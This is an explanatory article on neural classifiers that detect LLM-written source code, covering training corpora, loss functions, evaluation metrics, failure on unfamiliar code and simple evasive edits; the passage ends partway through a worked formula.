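# Detecting LLM-generated source code with neural classifiers, and testing the detectors against adversarial edits

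## What a code detector claims to know, and who relies on it

A code detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a piece of source code. An LLM is a neural network, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text and code one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a bracket. *LLMSniffer* (2026), a paper describing one such detector, defines the task as a function that maps any snippet to 0 for human-written or 1 for LLM-generated. Most detectors first compute a numerical score, then flag the code as LLM-generated if the score is above a threshold.

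*Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2023) describes GPTSniffer, an early detector for Java code that has the usual parts. It first splits the code into tokens, so that `int x = 5;` becomes `int`, `x`, `=`, `5` and `;`. An encoder called CodeBERT, already trained on millions of code samples, turns the tokens into a fixed-length list of numbers. A classifier, the last and smallest part, turns that list into a score. Training adjusts the network until its scores separate human-written examples from LLM-generated ones, using whatever differences the two sets happen to have rather than written rules about what LLM code looks like.

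Language-model statistics, watermarks and commit records can also provide evidence that an LLM wrote a piece of code, without a trained classifier. Language-model statistics measure how predictable a snippet is to an LLM, since LLM output tends to be more predictable than human work. A watermark is a statistical pattern that an LLM's operator places in its output. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that watermarking depends on the operator's cooperation. Commit records, which show who changed what and when in a version-control system, sometimes name the AI tool.

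### Who asks, and what a wrong answer costs

Teachers have the most familiar reason to check whether an LLM wrote a piece of code. Nguyen and colleagues worry that students who hand in ChatGPT's work miss the practice a programming course is meant to provide. Older tools are little help. Ma, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The "Code" of Ethics*, cite an experiment in which an LLM completed programming assignments without setting off MOSS, a widely used checker for copied student code. Students get grades they didn't earn when a detector misses LLM-generated code, and a false alarm can put a student who did the work in front of a misconduct panel.

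Recruiters set coding tests, and *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a detection contest, argues that fair hiring requires checking that people wrote the submissions. A detector's errors are harder to notice in hiring than in a classroom, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a score was the reason, and then nobody has reason to correct the detector.

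Open-source maintainers review pull requests, which are code changes that strangers propose. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality generated contributions. Contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of them. Most maintainers gave no reason for the label, and the stated reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". When a detector misses generated code, a volunteer spends an evening reviewing it, while a false alarm may drive a contributor away from the project.

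Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has banned LLM-generated posts since December 2022. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still gives the original grounds: the answers look plausible, are often wrong, and arrive faster than volunteers with the right expertise can check them. Detectors proved unreliable for enforcing the ban. Stack Exchange (2023), the network to which the site belongs, tested detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release and found that 32% were wrongly flagged, give or take 6 points. Counting a flag from either of two detectors pushed the error rate towards 50%. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered it to about 12%, which the company still considered too high. According to IT Brew's *stack overflow moderators strike after being told to let the chatgpt flow* (2023), a vice-president told reporters that moderators had suspended people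 whose questions and answers were original.

The company also reported that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their share of activity predicted, and attributed this to detectors' bias against non-native English. One commenter objected that ChatGPT might be more popular in some countries, which the suspension counts alone cannot rule out. The 32% figure is stronger evidence, because no post in that sample could have come from ChatGPT. But it describes how the prose detectors of 2023 performed on posts that mix English with code, and is weak evidence about a detector trained on code today. New questions on the site fell from 207,000 in March 2014 to 1,304 in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026).

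People who assemble large collections of code for research or model training use detectors to check many files at once. *SIEVE* (2026), a tool that gathers code from GitHub for researchers, attaches a detector score to every file so that users can filter by it. Discarding one human-written file by mistake hardly matters, unless the discarded files share a style and the collection loses that style altogether. If the detector misses LLM-generated code, that code stays in a corpus that somebody will later describe as human-written.

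### What the verdict leaves open

A flag supports one statement at most, that an LLM probably produced this text. The people above usually want to know something further.

Whether using an LLM to write code counts as cheating depends on the rules in force. Hora (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined the AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 14.9% forbid it, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it. Under most of these policies, LLM-written code breaks no rule, though hiding its origin might. In November 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with outright bans, including the browser engine Servo and the photo manager immich. Knowing whether an LLM wrote a patch is also not enough to judge its quality. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*,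 estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to one terminal library involve AI. The early AI fixes were not worth merging, but those from the past year have mostly been close to correct.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Wang and colleagues labelled code changes in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects and found some families of vulnerability overrepresented in the code their detector tagged as AI, with near-identical insecure templates appearing in unrelated projects. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) started from known bugs. It linked 10.79% of those from the US National Vulnerability Database and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, an automated bug-finding service, to LLM-generated code. Neither percentage can be converted to a risk per line without knowing how much of the code in those repositories came from LLMs. Detector errors also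 affect both studies' results. Still, a reviewer who inspected only flagged code would have missed about nine in ten of the known bugs.

Licences raise a separate question, part of which Ma and colleagues address with a different method. They test whether a model trained on a given human-written snippet by comparing the probability it assigns to the snippet with the probability a reference model assigns. If the snippet is much likelier under the first model, it was probably in that model's training data. The test requires access to those probabilities, which users of commercial services do not get. Even a positive result does not establish infringement, which depends on what the new code copies and what the licence allows. People copy licensed code too, and a detector that correctly labels their work human-written does not reveal the copying.

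### Reading a detector's numbers

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 samples from LLMs and 100 from people, and gets these counts:

| | Flagged as LLM-written | Passed as human-written |
|---|---|---|
| 100 LLM samples | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| 100 human samples | 10 false positives | 90 true negatives |

If a detector flags 80 of 100 LLM samples and 10 of 100 human samples, its recall, the share of LLM samples it flags, is 0.80. Its false positive rate, the share of human samples it flags, is 0.10. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 80 out of 90, or 0.89. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be lower if LLM code made up less than half of the samples.

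The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which comes to 0.84 here and drops sharply if either one is poor. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 calculated for human code as the class to find (precision 90/110, recall 90/100, F1 0.86), giving 0.85. Averaging penalizes a detector that flags everything. Such a detector has perfect recall, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, but its F1 on human code is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.33. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern for GPTSniffer, which scored 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 33% on several sets of Python code from sources outside its training data.

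All of these measures change with the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen LLM sample scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 means that every LLM sample scores higher than every human one.

A classifier with a high AUC can still produce a worrying number of false alarms. *SIEVE*'s classifier has an AUC of 0.990, a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.971 on 11,419 test samples, of which a little under half are human-written. Those figures imply that it flagged about 8.5% of the human samples. That rate may be fine for filtering a corpus, but a teacher with 200 honest submissions could expect 17 false alarms. This estimate optimistically assumes that student code resembles the test set, whose LLM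 samples came from the same models and prompts as the training data.

Comparing papers also requires checking which class each one calls "positive". Suh and colleagues use that label for human code, as does *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code* (Pan, Shin and colleagues, 2024), so a false positive in their tables is LLM code misclassified as human.

### Why code is harder to judge than prose

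A programmer often has only one acceptable choice for the next word or symbol, while someone writing English has several at most points. The programming language's grammar dictates brackets, keywords and separators. A semicolon at the end of a Java statement is predictable whether a person or a model wrote it, so its predictability doesn't help a detector tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPTZero, a commercial detector for prose, two Java solutions to the same exercise, one by a person and one by ChatGPT. GPTZero classified both as entirely human, yet highlighted lines in each as likely to be AI. One of those lines was `public static void main(String[] args)`, the standard opening of a Java program's main routine.

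Short tasks can be written in even fewer ways. A function that adds two numbers or reverses a string has only a handful of natural forms, so a competent person and an LLM will sometimes write identical code, and no classifier can distinguish the two versions.

The remaining freedom is largely in names, comments and layout. Layout is easily lost because many programmers run a formatter, which rewrites spacing and line breaks to a common standard. Such surface features can help a detector a great deal. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob (2026) reports that a classifier using only simple measurements of style and structure reached an AUC of 0.995 on a benchmark of 600,000 samples, matching one built on CodeBERT. But a formatter would not necessarily defeat every detector. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the tabs and line breaks from their mixed dataset, GPTSniffer's accuracy fell only from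 0.92 to 0.90, so it had other cues to use. The risk is probably greater when a detector is trained on code in its original layout and then used on formatted code.

### Prose detectors on code, 2023 to 2025

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the detectors available to teachers and moderators had been trained mainly on ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues tested two of them on 100 Java snippets each. GPTZero classified 64 correctly and OpenAI's own Text Classifier 61, compared with 99 for GPTSniffer, which had the advantage of training on solutions from the same textbook. The GPTZero figure is approximate at best, because the paper's own breakdown shows that it attributed only 12 of the 100 snippets to ChatGPT. Since 50 snippets came from ChatGPT and 50 from humans, it could have classified at most 62 correctly.

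Pan and colleagues ran a much larger test of five detectors, using 5,069 Python problems, each with a human and a ChatGPT solution, and a threshold of 0.5. GPTZero and DetectGPT both scored about 49% accuracy, but GPTZero flagged only 0.2% of ChatGPT's solutions and 0.7% of the human ones, while DetectGPT flagged 70% and 72%. Sapling, the most accurate of the five on unmodified code, reached 61% but flagged about half of the human solutions. Suh and colleagues later tested the same five detectors on code from four LLMs in three programming languages, and accuracy again stayed mostly below 60%.

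A lack of code in the training data explains a good part of this. *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) summarises an experiment in which six text detectors had AUCs of 0.40 to 0.50 on 226,000 code snippets, no better than chance. Further training on code raised one detector's AUC to between 0.77 and 0.98. Ma and colleagues found that such training can fail to carry over to code from other LLMs. They trained BERT, an encoder pretrained on prose, to detect LLM code, and it did almost as well as an encoder pretrained on code when the same LLM had written the training and test samples. But its AUC fell to nearly 0.50 for some pairings of different LLMs.

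Later text detectors have the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested seven on code in 2025 and found that each had high precision or high recall, but not both, so the team combined several into one system.

### Why a detector needs adversarial testing

OpenAI released its classifier with a warning that "AI-generated text can be edited easily to evade the classifier." Students, job applicants and contributors to projects that ban LLM-generated code benefit if a detector wrongly labels their code as human-written, and they can change the code before anyone scores it. The 2026 detection task at SemEval, a series of public contests in language processing, included a separate category for LLM-generated code intended to fool detectors.

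People also edit code without trying to evade a detector. They rename variables to suit a house style, delete comments and leave unused functions in place. Pan and colleagues automated some edits like these, replacing the variable names in ChatGPT's solutions with single letters or adding code that did nothing. Such edits raised the share that Sapling flagged by 9% to 15%, even though the programs still did the same job and came from the same model.

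## Training a neural classifier on human and LLM code

A detector learns from code labelled as human-written or LLM-generated. This training data can matter far more than the design of the network. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), Xu, Ni and colleagues tested a classifier that OpenAI had built to detect prose by GPT-2, an early LLM. It labelled half of their Java functions correctly, which is no better than chance. After further training on their code, it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 97% for CodeGPTSensor, the detector they had designed for this task.

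### Collecting code from people and from LLMs

Most human code in these collections comes from GitHub or programming-contest sites. Xu and colleagues started with CodeSearchNet, a public set of GitHub functions with their docstrings, the comments that describe what a function does. In April 2023 they asked ChatGPT to write a function matching each docstring, then paired its functions with the human ones to form a corpus called HMCorp. It has about 288,500 pairs in Python and 222,300 in Java, or 511,000 in all, although the paper's abstract gives 550,000. ChatGPT returned nothing usable for about one docstring in six, so the corpus leans towards tasks that a short description can specify.

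Because the human and LLM samples perform the same tasks, a classifier can't separate them by topic, as it could if the human samples were web servers and the LLM samples were sorting exercises. But it can still rely on other differences unrelated to authorship. In one HMCorp pair, both functions rotate a point around the origin, and ChatGPT's version has the return type `tuple[float, float]`. Python has supported that notation only since version 3.9, released in October 2020, while the human code comes from CodeSearchNet, which dates from 2019. A classifier that relies on the notation is partly distinguishing old code from new.

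Old human code is still useful because it is less likely to be mislabeled. Programmers can now commit a coding assistant's suggestions under their own names, and anyone who later collects those files will label them "human". *CoDet-M4* (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025) takes much of its human code from CodeSearchNet because that code predates the widespread use of such tools. The paper's dataset, also called CoDet-M4, has 499,467 samples in Python, Java and C++, with LLM code from five models.

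The largest of these corpora is DroidCollection, which has 1.06 million samples in seven programming languages (*Droid*; Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025). Its human code comes from GitHub projects, contest solutions and repositories that accompany research papers. The team did not exclude code written after coding assistants became popular, so some LLM-generated code is labelled as human, a problem they tried to address during training.

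DroidCollection's LLM code comes from 43 models in 11 families, including Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o. Much of the human code had no task description, so the team gave the code to an LLM and asked for a prompt that would produce something similar. Code generated to match a human sample may show only part of what models write, so the team also wanted LLM code with no human original. For this, they created programmer profiles from nine traits, such as field of work and commenting style, and had GPT-4o write a task for each profile.

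DroidCollection also includes code generated with different sampling settings. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the settings determine how it chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. The dataset includes code generated by greedy decoding, by sampling at temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, and by beam search, which develops several candidate outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable. Earlier research on prose had found greedy output the easiest to detect, so a corpus containing only greedy output could make detection look easier than it is.

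About 13% of DroidCollection is mixed-authorship code, which the team made in three ways:

- An LLM continued a human program after its first 10% to 85% of lines.
- An LLM received the beginning and end of a human program and filled in the middle.
- An LLM rewrote a whole human program, sometimes with an instruction to optimise it.

Here "mixed" refers to how the code was produced, which may not be visible in the text, since a complete rewrite may leave no human line intact. The rest of the corpus consists of human code (47% of the total), ordinary LLM code (25%) and code from models told or trained to write like people (15%).

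Cost limited the choice of models used to generate code for DroidCollection. Most are small enough to run locally, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The dataset therefore has no examples from the systems that write much of today's LLM code.

### Filtering and splitting the samples

Raw code collections contain much that would mislead a classifier. Xu and colleagues dropped functions whose docstrings contained web links, questions or notes such as "todo", along with routine functions that code editors generate automatically. For DroidCollection, Orel and colleagues removed files that did not parse as valid code, files with fewer than 6 or more than 300 lines, and near-duplicates.

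A stricter filter can introduce its own bias. *ChatGPT Code Detection* ran every solution against the task's test cases and kept only those that passed, which removed 72% of GPT-3.5's solutions and 29% of the human ones. A detector trained on the rest has no examples of wrong answers to learn from, though students submit many of them.

Developers then divide the samples, typically using 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 10% for the final test. If the samples include duplicates, a classifier can memorise one during training and then be tested on its copy. Different solutions to the same problem can cause a milder version of this. *ChatGPT Code Detection* reports accuracy about four percentage points higher with a random split than with one that kept all solutions to a problem on the same side. The paper recommends splitting by problem, since a detector in use will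 mostly be given code for problems it was not trained on.

### From code to a score

The tokeniser splits each sample into tokens, adds markers for the beginning and end, and cuts the sample off at a fixed length, so code past that point in a long file has no effect on the classifier's score. A shorter limit can make detection less reliable. The smaller version of DroidDetect, a detector that Orel and colleagues trained on DroidCollection, had an F1 of 0.992 with up to 512 tokens per sample, but only 0.919 with 128.

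The encoder then computes a list of numbers for each token, and these depend on the tokens around it, so the `x` in a loop gets different numbers from the `x` in a function's name. A common next step is to average the lists into one. In the CodeBERT version of the detector that Nirob tested, this average has 768 numbers. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

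*ŷ* = σ(*w* · *e* + *b*)

Here *e* is the averaged list, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, *ŷ*, is the detector's score.

Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so are the scores. Training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct labels:

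*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [*yᵢ* log *ŷᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *ŷᵢ*)]

*N* is the number of training samples, and Σᵢ sums the bracketed term over all of them. The label *yᵢ* is 1 if an LLM wrote sample *i* and 0 if a person did, and *ŷᵢ* is the score. θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. Since *yᵢ* is 0 or 1, only one half of the bracket counts for each sample. For LLM code, the loss is −log *ŷᵢ*, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1, so a confident mistake produces about 20 times the loss of a confident correct answer.

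The training program calculates how a tiny change to each number in θ would alter the loss, moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with another batch of samples. DroidDetect's training went through the whole dataset three times. Some developers adjust the encoder as well as the classifier, which is called fine-tuning. Nirob left the encoder frozen and trained only the classifier, which takes much less computation.

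### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, while Nirob tried different thresholds on the validation samples and kept the one with the highest F1. Neither method limits the rate of false alarms. Someone willing to flag 1% of human code could set the threshold so that only 1% of the human validation samples score above it. That limit will hold for new human code only if the new code resembles the validation samples.

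A score of 0.97 means a 97% probability that an LLM wrote the code only if the detector is calibrated, so that about 97% of the samples with that score are LLM code. *ChatGPT Code Detection* found large differences in calibration between classifiers. Some that combined many decision trees were almost perfectly calibrated. The neural networks gave nearly every sample a score close to 0 or 1, including samples they misclassified.

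### Early detectors and the contrastive loss

GPTSniffer, a 2023 detector for Java, applies this procedure fairly directly. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on a small collection whose core was 601 human and 609 ChatGPT solutions to textbook exercises. They called it a novel approach to recognising ChatGPT's code, but built it mainly as a tool for their experiments.

CodeGPTSensor, released a year later, changed both the encoder and the loss. Its encoder, UniXcoder, had learned during pretraining from comments and syntax trees as well as code. A syntax tree records how the parts of a program nest inside one another. Xu and colleagues also added a contrastive loss, which acts on the encoder's output directly by moving similar samples closer together and dissimilar ones further apart. They used a version called triplet loss, which compares three points at a time:

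loss = max(*d*(anchor, positive) − *d*(anchor, negative) + margin, 0)

The anchor is any sample, the positive is a sample that should lie close to it, and the negative is a sample from the other class. *d* is the distance between the encoder's outputs for two samples. The loss is zero when the negative's distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers for each sample, so that each sample is a point on a plane, and the margin is 1. A human-written anchor lies at (0, 0), a human-written positive at (0.6, 0.8) and an LLM-written negative at (1.5, 0). The distances from the anchor are 1.0 and 1.5, so the loss is 1.0 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. The loss is above zero because the negative is only 0.5 further from the anchor than the positive, which is less than the margin. If training moves the positive to (0.3, 0.4) and the negative to (1.8,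 0), the distances become 0.5 and 1.8. The sum is now −0.3, so the loss is zero and these three points no longer affect the network.

CodeGPTSensor uses the same function as both the anchor and the positive. Xu and colleagues ran each function through the encoder twice, with dropout setting a random tenth of the values to zero each time, so the two outputs differ slightly. The loss therefore never pulls two different human functions together, and most of its benefit must come from pushing the negative away.

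Adding the contrastive loss raised F1 slightly, from 0.986 to 0.992 on Python and from 0.961 to 0.968 on Java. GPTSniffer, retrained on HMCorp, scored 0.985 on Python and 0.949 on Java.

### More models and more classes

One weakness of both detectors is that all their LLM code came from ChatGPT. CoDet-M4 used GPT-4o as its commercial model and added four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Orel, Azizov and Nakov reached an F1 of 0.987 with ordinary fine-tuning of the UniXcoder encoder, even though they had removed all comments from the code. A version trained to identify which model wrote each sample reached an F1 of only 0.66, and it often confused one model with a retrained copy of it. Another version, with a third class for code of mixed authorship, reached 0.86.

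DroidDetect also has a third class. Orel and colleagues built it on ModernBERT, an encoder pretrained on both prose and code, in a Base version with 149 million parameters and a Large version with 396 million. They also tried adding a second network that takes each program's syntax tree as input. On its own, that network had an F1 of only 0.77 for human against LLM code, and adding it to ModernBERT made hardly any difference, so the final detector uses only the program's text.

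They then added a triplet loss and removed suspicious training samples. Unlike CodeGPTSensor's, this triplet loss uses the class labels, so it pulls different human programs towards each other. The table gives the weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) at each stage.

| Training method | Base, 2 classes | Large, 2 classes | Base, 3 classes | Large, 3 classes |
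|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.941 |
| With triplet loss | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| With suspicious samples also removed | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.952 |

The two-class results left almost no room for improvement. The largest gain came from adding the triplet loss to Base with three classes, but the starting figure of 0.905 is hard to trust because the same model scores at least 0.910 in every programming language in the paper's breakdown, and about 0.94 in most. The gain of 0.003 for Large is probably a better guide to what the triplet loss adds.

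To find suspicious samples, the team used Monte Carlo dropout. They randomly switched off parts of the trained detector's network while it classified human-labelled code, which shows how unsure the detector is about each sample. They then discarded the 7% of samples it was least sure about and trained again. They chose this method because networks learn patterns that hold across many samples before they memorise exceptions. A file labelled "human" that an assistant actually wrote is an exception, so the detector should be less sure about it.

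But a person whose style is unusual or resembles an LLM's would also produce uncertain samples. Removing that person's code teaches the detector that people do not write this way, which could increase false alarms for the people most at risk of them. The team had no independent record of who wrote the discarded files, so they could not check how many were mislabelled. The paper is also unclear about which samples they scored, since it mentions the human part of the test set and then describes removals from the training set. If the team also removed hard cases from the test set, part of the improvement would come from an easier test.

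### Detectors without a neural encoder

A developer can also write a program that measures properties of the code, such as line length or the number of loops, and train a classifier on the measurements. This takes little compute, and the classifier's decisions are easier to explain to someone whose code it flags. Nirob's classifier of this kind was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It matched the frozen CodeBERT version on AUC (0.995 against 0.994). The random forest wrongly flagged about 4% of human samples and the CodeBERT version about 3%, as calculated from the precision, F1 and accuracy that Nirob reports.

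Nirob never fine-tuned the encoder, so this near-tie is not evidence that measurements work as well as a neural detector. Neural detectors did clearly better in other comparisons. On CoDet-M4, a fine-tuned CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.957, against 0.888 for CatBoost, a tree-based classifier using measurements. On DroidCollection, Orel and colleagues gave CatBoost 733 measurements, and it averaged 0.900 across languages, against 0.972 for the fine-tuned CodeBERT.

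Zero-shot methods need no labelled code at all, because they rely on how predictable a sample is to an LLM. DetectGPT, one of the prose detectors that did badly on code, makes many small rewrites of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than the rewrites. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao, Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the rewrites with a faster calculation:

score(*x*) = (log *p*(*x*) − μ) / *s*

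To get log *p*(*x*), an LLM computes the probability of each token in the sample *x* given the tokens before it, and the method adds up the logarithms. μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the totals that would result from drawing a new token at every position from the LLM's own probabilities, with the preceding text left unchanged. If a sample's total is −40, μ is −46 and *s* is 3, its score is 2. The sample is noticeably more predictable than random draws from the model would be, which suggests that an LLM wrote it. A total of −47 would give a score of −0.33.

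This calculation suits code better than raw predictability does. If the LLM gives a semicolon a probability of 1, the semicolon adds nothing to log *p*(*x*), μ or *s*, so the score depends on places where the writer had a choice. When Orel and colleagues compared Fast-DetectGPT with four existing detectors that had not been trained on DroidCollection, it had the highest average F1, at 0.77 across languages and 0.68 across types of code. Even CatBoost did much better after training on the corpus.

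A detector can also score code with a different model from the one that wrote it, since the original model's probabilities are often unavailable. Xu and colleagues tested DetectGPT4Code, an adaptation of DetectGPT that estimates probabilities with a small code model. At a threshold meant to flag 10% of human functions, it flagged 24% of ChatGPT's Python functions and 12% of its Java functions.

### Which cues carry the signal

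People are very bad at telling LLM-generated code from human code. Xu and colleagues showed developers functions without comments, and the 44 completed questionnaires had an average accuracy of about 50%. In a similar study for *ChatGPT Code Detection*, 20 participants, nearly all with a master's degree or doctorate, averaged 49%.

A computer can do better than a human reader because it can calculate the combined weight of many weak clues, which people don't do as they read. *ChatGPT Code Detection* describes a simple classifier that recorded which tokens a program contained and compared how often each occurs in human and GPT-3.5 code. It was right 88% of the time. If 20 independent tokens each favour GPT by only 1.2 to 1, together they favour it by 38 to 1.

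Many of these clues come from names. In a sample of HMCorp pairs, about 95% of ChatGPT's function names came from words in the docstring. ChatGPT chose `add_request_response_pair` for a function described as "add a request, response pair to this cassette", while the human programmer had chosen `append`. ChatGPT's Python function names averaged 17.6 characters, compared with 13.6 for people. Some of this difference probably comes from the experiment, because the programmer was naming a function inside a larger project, where `append` was clear enough, while ChatGPT saw only the description. An assistant working inside the same project might well choose the short name too.

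Comments can help identify ChatGPT's code, since it left remarks such as "replace with your implementation" in about 14% of the sampled functions. But CodeGPTSensor clearly had plenty of other evidence. Its accuracy on Python fell only from 0.992 to 0.973 on code without comments, although its error rate more than tripled.

Indentation and blank lines were the strongest cues in Nirob's random forest, followed by nesting depth. *ChatGPT Code Detection* tested how much detection depends on layout by running every sample through the Python formatter Black. The best classifier using simple measurements, mostly of whitespace, dropped from 88% to 81% accuracy. The best classifier using token frequencies dropped from 98% to 94%, which suggests that layout helps but vocabulary alone is enough for high accuracy.

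Orel and colleagues found that punctuation, long explanatory comments, blank lines and extra spaces were the parts of a program that most influenced DroidDetect, though they caution that such analyses are noisy. The detector attributed one human program to an LLM, apparently because it contained the comment "Your code here", which is common in exercise templates as well as in LLM output. It also labelled one piece of LLM code as human, apparently because the file began with a copyright notice.

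### What near-perfect scores show

All four detectors do extremely well on test samples from the same collection as their training data:

| Detector | Encoder | Training data | Result on familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSniffer | CodeBERT | Paired textbook solutions, Java | Accuracy 1.00 |
| CodeGPTSensor | UniXcoder | HMCorp | F1 0.992 (Python), 0.968 (Java) |
| CoDet-M4's best model | UniXcoder | CoDet-M4 | F1 0.987 |
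| DroidDetect-Large | ModernBERT | DroidCollection | F1 0.993 |

These results show that the human and LLM samples in each collection differ consistently, and that a network can learn the difference well enough to classify new samples. A detector that fails this test is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. But the test samples share their websites, prompts, models and dates with the training samples, so any accidental difference between the two classes that helps the detector in training also helps it in the test.

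In CoDet-M4, the human and LLM samples happen to differ greatly in where they come from. About 92% of the test samples from LeetCode and similar exercise sites are LLM code, while most of those from GitHub and the contest site Codeforces are human. Guessing "LLM" for every sample from the exercise sites and "human" for the rest would be right 80% of the time. The UniXcoder detector must use more than the source of a sample, because its macro-F1 is at least 0.965 within each of the three sources. A single overall score would not have revealed the difference in sources.

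To test GPTSniffer on unfamiliar code, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on the textbook solutions and ran it on popular snippets that GitHub users had shared, along with ChatGPT's answers to unrelated questions. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.62. GPTSniffer still caught all 120 ChatGPT samples, but it also flagged 90 of the 120 human ones. One possible reason is that it had learned to recognize human code by a line such as `package ch_17.exercise17_06`, which began the textbook's human solutions but never appeared in ChatGPT's. Most other people's code doesn't contain this line.

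## Testing on unfamiliar code and mixed authorship

GPTSniffer's failure on GitHub code is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the code a detector was trained on and the code it later classifies. The new code may be in another programming language, come from another LLM, or belong to another domain, meaning it does a different kind of work. The ratio of human to LLM code can also shift, as when a detector trains on equal amounts of each and then classifies mostly human code.

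Testers should measure a detector's accuracy on unfamiliar code before they attack it. An attack succeeds when an edit reverses a correct verdict, so a detector that labels every program LLM-written would withstand every attack, even though it would mislabel all human-written code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 trained classifiers on unfamiliar code, and six of them appear to have behaved this way. Attack results are also hard to interpret when a detector gets most unfamiliar samples wrong, because there are few correct verdicts to reverse and those may all be easy cases.

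### One new domain or language at a time

DroidCollection covers three domains: general-use code (such as web servers and game engines), solutions to algorithmic contest problems, and code for research and data science. Orel and colleagues trained a separate copy of DroidDetect-Base on each domain and tested it on all three. The table gives the weighted F1 for telling human code from LLM code.

| Training code | General test code | Algorithmic test code | Research test code |
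|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 0.993 | 0.537 | 0.765 |
| Algorithmic only | 0.496 | 0.983 | 0.608 |
| Research only | 0.470 | 0.480 | 0.726 |
| All three | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.876 |

Random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.55 on this measure, unless one class outnumbered the other by more than four to one. So the copy that was nearly perfect on general code did no better than guessing on contest solutions, and the copy that was nearly perfect on contest solutions did no better than guessing on general code. The network can handle both, since the copy trained on all three domains did about as well on each as the copies trained on that domain alone. But that copy was not tested on an unfamiliar domain, so its results are weak evidence of how it would do on, say, the code in a car's braking system.

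The research row is odd because a detector trained on research code did worse on research code than one trained on general code. Research projects may have contributed too few samples to learn from, or their code may be so varied that more samples would not help much.

An unfamiliar programming language usually lowered scores less. Orel and colleagues trained six more copies on one language each, and these scored between 0.978 and 0.993 on their own language. The Java copy scored 0.964 on C# and 0.955 on C and C++, whose syntax is similar to Java's, but only 0.756 on Python. Every copy that had not trained on Python scored between 0.690 and 0.756 on it. Similar syntax doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. On Go, the Java copy scored 0.946 and the C/C++ copy 0.673, although Go resembles C at least as much as it resembles Java.

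### AICD Bench

AICD Bench, released in February 2026, tests detectors on code where both the language and the domain change. It has about 2 million samples in nine programming languages. The LLM code comes from 77 models in 11 families, and the newest models date from 2025. Orel and colleagues built the benchmark on DroidCollection and added PHP, Rust and code from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They also added 50,000 human programs from The Heap, a collection that does not overlap with DroidCollection's main sources, and 100,000 human programs that an LLM had rewritten.

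The benchmark has three tasks: telling human code from LLM code, naming the family of models that wrote a sample, and sorting code into four classes that include mixed authorship. For the first task, detectors train on 500,000 samples of algorithmic code in Python, Java and C++. The test set has a million samples and adds five more languages, as well as research and general-purpose code.

| Method | Macro-F1 on the binary task |
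|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to reason and then classify | 0.623 |
| Random guessing | 0.457 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.450 |
| Labelling everything human | 0.438 |
| Best classifier using word frequencies | 0.431 |
| DeBERTa, the best of six neural encoders | 0.341 |
| UniXcoder, the worst of the six | 0.255 |
| Six classifiers using measurements of syntax trees | 0.180 |

Every trained model scored below random guessing. The six lowest-scoring models used different learning methods but all scored exactly 0.1802, probably because they assigned the same label to every code sample.

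Suppose a detector labels everything LLM-written, and let *p* be the share of LLM code in the test set. Its recall on LLM code is 1 and its precision is *p*, so its F1 for that class is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). It never labels anything human, so its F1 on human code is zero. The macro-F1 is the average of the two:

macro-F1 = *p*/(1 + *p*)

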